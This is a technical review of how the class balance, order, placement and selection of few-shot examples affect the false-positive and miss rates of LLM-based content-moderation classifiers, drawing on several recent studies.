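With Gemma-4 26B, switching from a proportional to a balanced prompt sends reviewers more tweets, and the extra ones are fairly likely to be criminal. Per 1,000 tweets, the proportional prompt sends reviewers about 164, of which 80 are criminal. The balanced prompt sends about 50 more, of which roughly 14 are criminal. That is more than 25%, compared with about 6% of all the tweets that the proportional prompt lets through. The case for the balanced prompt is much weaker with EuroLLM. It sends reviewers about 590 of the 1,000 tweets instead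 of 124, and only 12% of the extra ones are criminal, compared with 8% of all the tweets that the proportional prompt lets through.

The case for proportional examples is stronger when flagged posts are removed automatically, because every wrong flag deletes a post that breaks no rule. With balanced examples, between 56% and 81% of removals would be wrong, depending on the model. Proportional examples lower this to between 47% and 60%, which is still far too high for a system that acts without review. The macro F1 advantage of proportional examples is also small for the best model, at 0.009, and it did not carry over to held-out tweets.

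Compared with balanced examples, proportional examples avoid about 2.7 wrong flags for each additional miss with Gemma-4 26B, 3 with Qwen, 6 with Gemma-4 E4B and 7.5 with EuroLLM. If a miss does more harm than that number of wrong flags, balanced examples are better. Proportional examples become more attractive when violations are rarer. On a platform where 3% of posts are violations, they would avoid nearly five times as many wrong flags per additional miss at the same error rates, from about 13 with Gemma-4 26B to 36 with EuroLLM.

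They also make proportional examples harder to write. At a prevalence of 3%, a proportional prompt needs about 33 examples to include one violation. With only eight examples it would include none, and Liu's experiments with "cat" and "dog" labels showed that a model can do badly when one label never appears. When violations are rare, operators with short prompts have to overstate the share of violations to include any. Gnadt and colleagues tested only the two mixes, so their results don't show whether two or three violating examples in eight would be a good compromise.

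### How well does the odds formula predict the change?

The change from four criminal examples in eight to one in eight is the same as in the Bayesian calculation above. It divides the odds of a violation by seven under the simple formula and by four under the add-one rule of He and colleagues. Testing either prediction against error rates requires an assumption about how many tweets are borderline.

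A standard choice is to assume that the evidence in the text, measured as log-odds, follows two bell curves with the same spread, one for criminal and one for non-criminal tweets. Let *d* be the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, which measures how well the model separates the classes. Let *t* be the log-odds that the text must supply before the model flags a tweet, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

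$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{t}{d}\right), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2} - \frac{t}{d}\right)$$

The two error rates with balanced examples determine *d* and *t* for each model. Switching to proportional examples should leave *d* unchanged and raise *t* by ln 7 (1.95) under the simple formula or ln 4 (1.39) under the add-one rule. The table gives the predicted and observed false-positive and false-negative rates, in that order.

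| | Predicted, odds divided by 7 | Predicted, odds divided by 4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 1%, 72% | 3%, 60% | 10%, 39% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 2%, 79% | 7%, 63% | 12%, 48% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1%, 85% | 3%, 73% | 4%, 68% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 2%, 85% | 9%, 67% | 8%, 57% |

The simple formula and the add-one rule both predict the direction of the change correctly but overstate the number of misses in every model. The simple formula is far off throughout. The add-one rule comes close for Qwen and for EuroLLM's false positives, but not for Gemma-4 26B, where dividing the odds by about 1.5 would be enough to explain the change. For Gemma-4 E4B and Qwen, dividing by about three fits best.

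The calculation also separates a moved threshold from a change in accuracy. In the two Gemma models and Qwen, *d* stays within 0.1 of its value with balanced examples. Changing the balance therefore had roughly the same effect as moving a threshold, and did not much change how well these models told criminal tweets from others. EuroLLM's *d*, however, rises from 0.93 to 1.24. Proportional examples apparently made it better at separating the two classes as well as more cautious.

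At least two things could explain why the observed changes are smaller than predicted. The models may give the example labels less weight than a Bayesian learner would, or they may be overconfident, with scores so far from the threshold that the same shift changes fewer verdicts. The published results contain only verdicts, and the models' probabilities would be needed to tell which explanation is right. The experiment also changed the content of the examples along with the label counts. It replaced three criminal tweets with three similar non-criminal ones, which may have taught the model something about the boundary.

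The differences between models matter when correcting the skew with a formula. In *Enhancing In-Context Learning via Implicit Demonstration Augmentation*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) adjust predictions using the logarithm of each label's share among the examples, and suggest that the strength of this adjustment can stay fixed. They report results for models such as GPT-2. Among the models Gnadt and colleagues tested, a strength that suited EuroLLM would probably overcorrect Gemma-4 26B.

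### A skew that needs no language model

Some of this effect would occur even if the language model had no bias. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that decides by counting votes.

1. A trained model turns a post, including any images, audio and video, into a short structured description that keeps the suspicious passages word for word.
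2. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar two posts are.
3. The system looks up the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled posts.
4. Each of these cases votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

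No language model takes part in the vote. Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had labeled safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk. They changed the ratio between the most and least common labels in the library while keeping the library's size and the test posts the same.

| Most common to least common label | 1:1 | 2:1 | 4:1 | 8:1 |
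|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 83.8% | 81.8% | 76.5% | 69.3% |
| Recall on the worst label | 76.6% | 71.9% | 63.7% | 51.4% |

At a ratio of 8:1, the system misses nearly half of the posts with the label it handles worst, up from less than a quarter with a balanced library. Recall on the worst label falls by 25.2 points but macro F1 by only 14.5, so an average over labels again understates the damage. Lu and colleagues don't say which label was the worst, so it's unclear whether the system became too strict or too lenient.

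The vote follows the same odds formula as the idealised Bayesian learner. The number of nearby cases with a given label depends on how typical the post is of that label and how many cases in the library have it. Suppose that with a balanced library a low-risk post gets ten votes for "low risk" and six for "safe". If "safe" cases become eight times as common as "low risk" ones, the expected vote is about 3 for "low risk" and 13 for "safe", and the system passes the post as safe. This calculation doesn't involve recency, the meaning of label words or attention heads. A few-shot prompt with examples from a lopsided library could carry over the same skew before the language model adds any of its own.

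Errors on rare labels also rise because the library contains fewer cases to match, but another test by Lu and colleagues suggests that this is only part of the explanation. A balanced library of 5,000 cases, about 1,250 per label, reached a macro F1 of 72.3%. The 8:1 library scored three points lower, even though it must have had more cases of every label, with at least 1,600 for the rarest.

Lu and colleagues recommend a balanced library, while Gnadt and colleagues found higher macro F1 with proportional examples. The results probably differ because the two tests used different mixes of posts. The precision and recall that Lu and colleagues report for their validation posts imply about three risky posts for every safe one, as there would be if the four levels were equally common. If the posts in their imbalance test had the same mix, the balanced library was also proportional, and both studies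 that varied the balance found the highest macro F1 when the examples had the same mix as the test items. A balanced set would also be proportional for Wu and colleagues, who drew both their examples and their test items from evenly split data. On a real feed, where most posts are safe, a balanced library would probably produce more false positives than the CaseLaw results suggest.

### Long prompts full of one-sided examples

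*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with 128 to 1,024 examples, enough for even a rare label to appear many times. Between 66% and 95% of the examples had the same label. Four models had to judge whether single steps in worked solutions to logic, arithmetic and sorting problems were correct, and most of the example steps were. Although this was not a moderation task, the incorrect steps are comparable to violations because they are the rare items that the classifier should catch.

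The average balanced accuracy was 59.9%, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. The models accepted 86% of the correct steps on average but rejected only 34% of the incorrect ones. Llama-3.1-8B rejected fewer than 1% of the incorrect steps in each of the five tasks. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal such failures. On one task, Qwen3.5-27B judged 85% of all steps correctly but caught only 42 of the 104 mistakes.

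Balanced accuracy was lowest (53%) on the task with the most one-sided examples, where 95% of the example steps were correct, and highest (67%) on the task with the least one-sided examples, where 66% to 70% were correct. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, and Mo and colleagues did not repeat them with balanced examples, so it isn't clear how much of the failure the imbalance caused. On word sorting, however, Qwen3.5-9B erred against the majority label, rejecting every step although 82% of its examples were labeled "correct".

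Mo and colleagues showed that the examples contained information that the models failed to use. They gave the same examples to a separate predictor designed for tables of data, which worked from the language models' internal representations and simple word statistics. Its average balanced accuracy was 74.4%, and it rejected 69% of the incorrect steps. With Llama's representations, it reached 83% on logical deduction, where Llama itself scored 50%. As in Liu's experiments, a model's internal state could hold much of the information needed for the right answer even when the few-shot prompt produced the majority label. But the predictor did little better than the prompts on the most one-sided task, so very lopsided examples remained a problem.

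### Balance within groups of people

A prompt can be balanced overall and still lopsided for posts about a particular group. Suppose it has four violating and four safe examples. Four of the eight mention one religious group, and three of those are violations. The other four mention a second group, and only one of those is a violation. A model might keep a separate expectation for each group, based on these proportions. If a post's wording favored neither label, that model would give it a 75% probability of being a violation if it was about the first group, and 25% if it was about the second.

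*BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) found that the balance of labels among the examples affects how models classify medical images. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received labelled photographs of skin lesions and judged whether new lesions were malignant. As the share of malignant examples rose, the share of malignant predictions rose almost linearly. When the number of examples stayed fixed but malignancy was more common among the examples from one skin tone than from the other, the models' predictions for the two groups diverged in most cases, by up to 30 percentage points. In a similar test with chest X-rays of men and women, the difference reached only about 10 points.

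Xu and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how easily a model can recognise the group. The models identified skin tone very accurately from the photographs but were much worse at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray. If this explanation is right, text moderation could be vulnerable to the same effect, because posts often name the group they are about.

Giving both skin-tone groups the same share of malignant examples did not make the models' predictions equal across groups. GPT-4o showed little difference between skin tones without examples, but with balanced examples it predicted malignancy about 10 points more often for darker skin. Gemini's gap was about 20 points without examples, and balanced examples reduced it slightly. GPT-4o's F1 improved for darker skin and worsened for lighter skin, whichever skin tone the examples showed. Xu and colleagues therefore advise matching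 the share of each label in the examples to the target population, both overall and within each group, and checking the results for each group separately.

Moderation research seems to have no direct counterpart to this experiment. The closest study is *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' recall in detecting toxic posts aimed at different racial groups. It varied which groups the ten prompt examples came from, but not the share of toxic examples within each group. Choosing examples about the same group as the new post was among the least successful methods, and a sample that represented all groups did somewhat better.

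Even randomly chosen examples could widen or narrow the differences in how a model treated the groups. With OpenAI's davinci-003, adding them widened the largest gap in recall between groups from about 15 to 26 points. With Google's Flan-UL2, the gap narrowed from 29 to 16. F1 rose for both models, by 6 and 8 points, so comparing only overall scores would have missed that the gap grew in one model and shrank in the other.

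## How much does the order of the examples matter?

Changing only the order of a prompt's examples can also change the verdicts. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, and an operator usually uses whichever one they happened to type. Wu and colleagues measured how much the order affects the detection of illicit adverts. Half of their 5,600 items came from Twitter and half from search results, with equal numbers of illicit and benign items from each, and they kept a fifth for testing. They compared six open models, most with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ran the order tests on the best, Mistral-7B.

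They shuffled the same examples several times and calculated the standard deviation of F1 across the shuffles.

| Examples in the prompt | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of F1 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, two random orders of the same eight examples differ by about 0.05 in F1 on average. With 64 examples, the difference is about 0.007. It shrank much less when the model sorted items into 13 categories, where the standard deviation stayed between about 0.013 and 0.018 at every prompt length. Even 64 examples provide only about five per category, so the number of examples per label may matter more than the total.

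Wu and colleagues conclude that operators with moderately long prompts can safely ignore the order of the examples, but their next experiment shows that this holds only if the examples are well mixed.

### Shuffled and grouped examples

In that experiment, Wu and colleagues grouped all the examples of one class at the start or end of the prompt. With 32 or more examples, accuracy was noticeably lower than when the classes were mixed. Mistral flagged many more benign items when the illicit examples came last. Putting the benign examples last suppressed these false positives but risked missing more illicit items. The moderation task thus showed the same recency bias that Zhao and colleagues described in 2021.

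Random shuffling could hardly have revealed the problem in long prompts, because it rarely separates the classes completely when there are many examples. With two illicit and two benign examples, one shuffle in three separates them. With four of each, one in 35 does, and with sixteen of each, about one in 300 million. The small standard deviation for long prompts therefore describes only orders that mix the classes.

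A calculation shows why the bias from grouping examples by label doesn't fade as the prompt grows. Suppose the last example has twice the weight of the first, with the weights rising evenly in between. That ratio is within the range implied by Gao and Gao's measurements of attention heads. If position made no difference, each label in a balanced prompt would have 50% of the total weight.

| Examples | Typical deviation from 50% after shuffling | Share of the last label when grouped |
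|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 points | 61% |
| 8 | 4 points | 60% |
| 16 | 3 points | 59% |
| 64 | 1 point | 58% |

In a long shuffled prompt, each label gets some early and some late positions, so the effects of position nearly cancel. They don't cancel when the examples are grouped by label, because one label gets all the late positions.

The calculation predicts a steady lean, but the loss of accuracy from grouping grows with the number of examples. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found the same contrast in much longer prompts. Across their classification tasks, shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. Sorting the examples by label made little difference in short prompts, but on a task with 151 labels, it lowered the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples.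 Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a model interprets each example partly through its neighbours and needs examples with other labels close by. In a long sorted prompt, most examples have only neighbours with the same label.

Grouping also hurt larger models. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) found that it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's performance by 20.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 22.3%. Both models are now old, and neither this test nor the one by Bertsch and colleagues involved moderation.

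Operators can easily group a prompt's examples by label without noticing. This happens when they copy the examples in order from a spreadsheet sorted by label, or from a policy document that lists forbidden posts before permitted ones. Software that finds similar violating and safe posts in separate searches also returns two blocks unless it mixes them afterwards.

### Violating examples first or last

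Grouping can have a large effect in short prompts too. Gnadt and colleagues arranged their eight example tweets at random, with the criminal ones first, or with the criminal ones last. The table gives precision and recall for criminal tweets, in that order, averaged over balanced and proportional prompts.

| Model | Criminal first | Random | Criminal last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.50, 0.62 | 0.45, 0.68 | 0.43, 0.70 |
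| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.34, 0.68 | 0.32, 0.67 | 0.30, 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.57, 0.34 | 0.41, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.63 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.42, 0.52 | 0.29, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 |

In three of the four models, putting the criminal tweets last raised recall and lowered precision. Qwen changed the most: moving the criminal tweets from first to last raised the share of criminal posts it caught from 34% to 63%, and the share of its flags that were wrong from 43% to 69%. Tan and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the older Qwen2.5 models.

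Gemma-4 E4B is the exception. Its precision and recall were both lowest when the criminal tweets came last, so this order made it less accurate rather than just more likely to flag tweets.

In all four models, macro F1 was highest when the criminal tweets came first and lowest when they came last. For triage, Gnadt and colleagues still prefer balanced prompts with the criminal tweets last, although that order doesn't suit Gemma-4 E4B.

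Order affected macro F1 more in balanced prompts than in proportional ones. Going by the published averages, EuroLLM's macro F1 in balanced prompts was about 0.55 with the criminal tweets first and 0.36 with them last. In proportional prompts, it was between 0.64 and 0.67 for all three orders. The effect may be smaller there partly because a proportional prompt has only one criminal tweet to move.

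But moving that one tweet changed EuroLLM's errors considerably. When the tweet came last, precision was 0.34, compared with an average of 0.51 for the other two orders. Recall was at least 0.50, compared with an average of at most 0.39 for the other two. The gain in recall offset the loss of precision, so macro F1 barely changed.

Qwen is an exception to the general pattern, because order changed its macro F1 in proportional prompts too, and in the opposite direction. In balanced prompts, putting the criminal tweets first gave 0.70, while the other two orders averaged 0.59. In proportional prompts, it gave 0.61, while the others averaged 0.66. Non-criminal tweets at the end probably make Qwen flag fewer tweets. This would help when balanced examples have made it flag too many, but hurt when proportional examples have already made it miss most criminal tweets.

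### Order compared with the choice of examples

Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's accuracy almost as much as replacing them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested both changes on general tasks such as sorting news by topic, answering exam questions and solving maths problems. For each task and model, they drew ten random sets of examples and ran every set in ten random orders. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 0.0197 when they reordered a set and 0.0225, or 14% more, when they swapped one set for another and kept the arrangement fixed. On classification tasks alone, the difference was 9%.

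The 15 models ranged from half a billion to 27 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Larger models were usually steadier. In GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (0.0234 against 0.0198). Because both the sets and the orders were random, the experiment shows that an unlucky order can do about as much damage as an unlucky set. It doesn't show how much an operator could gain by choosing examples carefully, or lose by sorting them by label.

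Software that picks examples by their similarity to the new item also needs a rule for where to put the closest match. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on YouTube videos, which four models classified as harmful or harmless from their titles. Putting the most similar video last, right before the new one, improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B did better with the examples in the order the selection method chose them. Mistral-7B didn't benefit from having the closest match last, even though that match often has the right label and the model showed a strong recency bias in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

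Examples can also be ordered so that their labels form a regular pattern. *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested five orders on three models, with two or three examples per class. Four of the orders either grouped or alternated the classes, and began with either the most or the least common class in the dataset. The fifth was random. The study used four tasks, including detecting sarcasm and emotions, and repeated every setting with ten sets of examples.

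Alternating between classes, from the most to the least common, worked best on average for both Llama models, but the gains were small. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.741 with this pattern, 0.726 with a random order and 0.714 with the examples grouped by class in the same most-to-least-common order. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.3-70B were 0.793, 0.786 and 0.784. Mixtral-8x7B did slightly better with the grouped version, at 0.793 against 0.791.

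Order still matters when the examples alternate between labels, because one label must come last. In the sarcasm task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.778 when the alternating examples ended with a sarcastic one and 0.706 when they ended with a sincere one.

The results for rare classes are the most relevant to moderation. In the emotion task, only 9% of the test items expressed optimism. All three models had their best F1 for this class when the examples were grouped, with the optimistic ones last. The gain over a random order was 0.01 to 0.02, and the grouped order did worse than the random one on the task as a whole. Most of Gnadt and colleagues' models also had higher recall when the criminal tweets came last, though that effect was much larger.

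### Where the whole block of examples goes

Operators also choose where in the prompt the examples go. Chat models receive a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and then a user message with the item to judge. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five examples between four places: the start of the system prompt, the end of the system prompt, the start of the user message, and the end of the user message, after the question. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, none of them moderation.

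On multiple-choice exam questions, average accuracy was 69% or 70% with the examples in any of the three positions before the question, and the differences between those positions were not statistically significant. Accuracy was 45% with the examples after the question and 34% with no examples. Guessing would score about 25% on these questions, so the examples may have helped partly by showing the models how to format an answer. If so, moving the examples to the end could cause a smaller drop for a classifier that already answers reliably with one word. Still, there is little reason to put examples after the post, since that puts other posts' labels between the post and its verdict.

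Moving the examples within a prompt can change the verdicts on individual items even when accuracy stays similar. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the user message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and under 10% of those from the 70-billion version. Small models usually did best with the examples in the system prompt, while the 70-billion model did best with them at the start of the user message. An operator who moves the examples, even just to tidy up a prompt, should measure both error rates again.

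Swapping the two answer letters can have an even larger effect. It reversed some models' lean in *Safety-Flag*, and it cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate from 97% to 33% on a test set with many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### What the remedies cost

Mixing the labels takes no extra work and avoids the worst orders. But a fixed mixed order still ends with one label, which may bias the classifier towards that label on every post. Shuffling the examples for each post prevents this constant bias, but two identical posts may then get different verdicts, which is hard to justify to the person whose post was removed. Shuffling also takes more computation because, as Bertsch and colleagues point out, a system can process a fixed block of examples once and reuse the result.

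Another remedy, which Wu and colleagues suggest for very short prompts, is to classify each post under several orders and average the results. If the orders act independently, averaging over *m* of them divides the standard deviation by √*m*. An operator with eight examples would then need about ten orders to reduce it from 0.048 to 0.015, the figure Wu and colleagues measured for a single order of 16 examples. Matching the stability of 64 examples would take about 60 orders. Adding examples therefore takes much less computation than averaging, if the operator has more labelled posts to add.

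If the weight of an example rises evenly from the first position to the last, two calls per post might be enough to average out the effect of order. Running the examples in one order and then in reverse would give each example the same average weight. Real models may not follow this pattern, and averaging over orders can't remove a bias toward one label that comes from the class balance or from the model itself.

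An operator can also search for a good order once and keep it. The simplest method is to score random orders on labelled data and take the best. Li and colleagues found that, in classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they had tried, and that using more than about 250 labelled items added little. However, if a classifier is 85% accurate with the best order, 98% of that is 83.3%, and that 1.7-point gap is nearly as large as the typical variation between random orders.

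Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, developed a more thorough search:

1. Start with every order equally likely and draw 15 of them.
2. Score each one on labelled data and keep the best three.
3. Make orders that resemble these three more likely, and draw 15 again.
4. After 15 rounds, draw ten final candidates and choose the best on separate data.

They tested their method on five text classification tasks. With eight examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6% without any search, 74.8% after a random search of the same size and 76.1% with the best version of their method. The benefit depended heavily on the task. In classifying sentences as subjective or objective with 32 examples, that version raised accuracy from 79.2% to 86.0%, while random search reached 82.3%. On film reviews with 32 examples, neither search gained more than 0.3 points. Some orders of the examples in a long prompt can evidently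 be much better than a typical one, even though random shuffling seldom finds them.

The table compares the resources each method needs. The figure for the learned search assumes that the search scores every order on all the data reserved for it.

| Remedy | Extra model calls | Labelled posts needed beyond the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the labels | none | none |
| Averaging over ten orders | nine for every post, permanently | none |
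| Random search | 4,000 to 8,000, once | about 250 |
| Learned search | up to about 182,000, once | 1,000 |

For a platform that classifies a million posts a day, even the learned search takes far less compute than averaging, but the operator has to repeat it whenever the examples change. When software retrieves new examples for every post, there is no fixed set to arrange, so the operator can choose only a general rule, such as putting the violating examples last.

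The labelled sample must also contain enough violations. At a prevalence of 3%, a random sample of 250 posts contains only seven or eight, too few to tell which order misses the fewest. An operator would have to add known violations and compare the orders on both false-positive and false-negative rates, because the order with the highest accuracy may be one that flags very little.

An order that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. Li and colleagues found that the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than an average order on a different set. Gnadt and colleagues tested Gemma-4 26B on 577 held-out tweets. The combination of class balance and order that had scored best in their earlier tests, proportional with the criminal tweets first, reached a macro F1 of 0.70, while balanced examples in random order reached 0.72. The tuning brought no visible benefit,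 but the difference could easily be chance, since only about 75 of the held-out tweets were criminal if their prevalence matched the rest of the data.

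## Does it help to choose the examples more carefully?

An operator with thousands of labelled posts can fit only a few of them into a prompt. The simplest method is to pick them at random, either once for all the posts being classified or again for each one. Researchers have tried several alternatives.

- Similarity selection, or retrieval, looks up the labelled posts most like the new one. A lexical method such as BM25 scores each labelled post by the words it shares with the new post, and rare words count for more. A semantic method uses a separate model to turn each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the posts with the most similar embeddings.
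- Diversity selection avoids showing eight versions of the same post. Gnadt and colleagues sorted the criminal tweets into four clusters by their embeddings, did the same for the non-criminal ones, and drew one tweet at random from each cluster.
- Prototypical selection averages the embeddings of all posts with a given label and takes the posts closest to that average. This gives a fixed set of typical threats, typical insults and so on.
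- Searched selection tests whole sets. Gnadt and colleagues drew 30 sets of four criminal and four non-criminal tweets, used each set to classify the same 300 other tweets, and kept the one with the highest macro F1.

Some methods combine these ideas. Bonagiri and colleagues chose examples that together covered as many aspects of a new video title as possible, instead of several that all matched the same aspect.

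### When the nearest posts set the class balance

If the operator doesn't fix how many examples come from each class, similarity selection changes the class balance with every post. Suppose two new posts arrive at the neighbourhood forum. "Leg day is going to kill me" is a joke, but the eight most similar posts in the library all contain "kill", and six of them are threats. "Does your daughter still walk home alone?" is a veiled threat, but seven of its eight nearest posts are harmless chat about children and school. The odds formula gives these probabilities of a violation:

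| New post | What the text favours | Four examples of each class | Eight nearest posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym joke | Safe, 3 to 1 | 25% | 50% (6 violating, 2 safe) |
| Veiled threat | Violating, 3 to 1 | 75% | 30% (1 violating, 7 safe) |

A threshold of 50% comfortably separates the two posts when the prompt contains four examples of each class. If the prompt uses the eight nearest posts instead, the joke scores higher than the threat, so no threshold can classify both correctly. A fixed but lopsided set is easier to correct because it shifts scores uniformly, and a new threshold can undo that shift.

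However, the labels of similar posts are also useful evidence. Gnadt and colleagues tested a simple program that gives each tweet the label of the labelled tweet whose words match it best. It caught 36% of the criminal tweets and wrongly flagged about 8% of the others (calculated using the formula for the false-positive rate). A criminal tweet was more than four times as likely as a non-criminal one to have a criminal tweet as its closest match. A class quota, which fixes the number of examples from each class, removes this information from the prompt along with the skew.

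*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) compared retrieval with and without quotas in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For detecting spam text messages, retrieval with quotas worked best in all three. Without quotas the results were unstable, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. A shortage of spam examples could explain this, since only 13% of the labelled messages were spam. But Llama also did poorly without quotas on toxic comments, where the library was evenly split, so a balanced library evidently doesn't guarantee a good mix of examples for each post.

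### Why two studies disagree about retrieval

Wu and colleagues found that retrieving examples clearly helped detect illicit adverts. With Mistral-7B, both lexical and semantic retrieval beat random choice at almost every prompt length. The gap was widest with eight or fewer examples, where results from random choice also varied most, and it narrowed from 32 examples on. When the model sorted items into 13 categories, retrieval kept a substantial lead even in long prompts.

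Gnadt and colleagues found much smaller differences. The table gives macro F1 with eight examples, averaged over four versions of the instructions. The last column gives the difference between the best and worst of six methods, including two not shown in the table.

| Model | Random | Diverse | Similar meaning | Similar words | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.696 | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.693 | 0.016 |
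| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.607 | 0.594 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.595 | 0.596 | 0.579 | 0.583 | 0.019 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.054 |

Semantic retrieval beat random choice clearly only in EuroLLM, the weakest model, and did worse than random choice in Qwen.

The disagreement may come partly from how each study chose its random examples. Gnadt and colleagues always used four examples of each class in this test, even when they chose at random. Wu and colleagues mention no such quota. If they drew freely from their evenly split data, one in eight four-example prompts would contain only one label, and Liu's experiments with "cat" and "dog" showed how badly such prompts can perform. This rarely happens in longer prompts, where Wu and colleagues saw the gap between retrieval and random choice narrow. Retrieval might therefore have looked better partly because some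 of the random prompts contained only one label.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the task matters as well. (Their study shares an author, Mi, with the one by Wu and colleagues.) The table compares choosing examples at random with semantic retrieval, both with equal numbers of examples per class. Each figure is the method's best F1 across all prompt lengths.

| Model | Spam: random, similar | Toxic comments: random, similar | Film reviews: random, similar |
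|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970, 0.994 | 0.971, 0.971 | 0.959, 0.945 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.906, 0.961 | 0.957, 0.954 | 0.958, 0.936 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.920, 0.957 | 0.957, 0.955 | 0.953, 0.943 |

Retrieval helped all three models with spam, made almost no difference with toxic comments and made results slightly worse with film reviews. Spam and illicit adverts often repeat the same formulas, so a search is likely to find a near-copy of the new item with the right label. In another test, Wu and colleagues hid the test item itself, with its correct label, among up to 127 random examples. Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small stayed almost perfectly accurate, which shows that models can use such a copy, but Qwen got worse as the number of random examples grew.

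Similar examples are less informative for judging whether an insult is criminal than for classifying adverts. Two tweets can use the same abusive word, but only one may be criminal, because the legal test also depends on who the target is and whether the topic is of public interest.

Retrieving examples similar to the input can also work less well than choosing them at random when a label covers very different things. Zhang and colleagues merged spam, toxic comments and negative reviews into one "harmful" class. Retrieval did better in short prompts, but random choice did better in long ones. Llama's best F1 was 0.918 with random examples and 0.863 with similar ones. They suggest that variety matters more than similarity once a prompt has enough examples.

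### What selection does to the two error rates

When Gnadt and colleagues put all six legal questions in the prompt, Gemma-4 26B scored 0.717 with random examples and 0.733 with similar ones. By the same formula, and assuming a prevalence of 13%, similar examples lowered its false-positive rate from about 17% to 14% but raised the share of criminal tweets it missed from 21% to 26%. An operator using the model for triage might well prefer the random examples, despite the lower score.

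EuroLLM gained more, with its false-positive rate falling from about 72% to 59% while its recall stayed at 87%. That removes more than 110 wrong flags per 1,000 tweets without adding missed violations. Qwen got worse on both measures with similar examples, wrongly flagging about 30% of acceptable tweets instead of 27% and missing 29% of violations instead of 23%. An operator can't tell from another model's results whether similar examples will help or hurt.

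Adding examples often improved classification more than choosing them carefully. When Gnadt and colleagues increased the number of examples from eight to 32, macro F1 rose by 0.077 in Gemma-4 E4B, 0.076 in EuroLLM and 0.057 in Qwen. Each gain was larger than the gap between the best and worst selection methods for that model. Gemma-4 26B did not improve with the longer prompt.

The searched set, a fixed set of eight tweets, did better than any retrieval method. With it, Gemma-4 26B scored 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the best retrieval method under the same instructions. With a shorter instruction that only named the sections of the law, another searched set scored 0.723 against 0.695. Each search took 9,000 model calls, but the operator can then use the same prompt for every post.

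The content of the better set may explain why it works better. All four criminal examples insult a particular person. The four non-criminal ones are also crude or violent, but none is mainly an insult to one individual. This contrast might show the model where the legal boundary lies, while similar tweets may differ only in topic. But the search chose the set by its score, and nobody has tested this explanation.

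Gnadt and colleagues also don't say whether the 300 tweets they used for the search counted towards the final score. These are only 9% of the labelled tweets, so any overlap could probably explain only a small part of the improvement. A larger gap is that they ran the search for only one model and didn't test either set of examples on the held-out tweets.

### Similar examples and false positives on Bluesky

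The largest harm from similar examples appears in ModerationBench, the set of 4,000 Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled by hand. It has four parts of 1,000 posts each:

- random posts, of which 2.7% are unsafe
- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as violations, of which 83.7% are unsafe
- posts that closely resemble those but had no such label, of which 34.6% are unsafe
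- posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, none of them unsafe

Many posts include images, so Majumdar and colleagues tested models that process text and images. They gave each model short definitions of the violation labels, ten examples for each of nine labels, such as "rude", "threat" and "nudity", and ten safe examples. They chose the examples at random, by selecting prototypes, or by similarity to the new post.

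On the random posts, the average false-positive rate over ten models was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. That is about 130 wrong flags per 1,000 posts with prototypical examples and 280 with similar ones. The sample contained only 27 violations.

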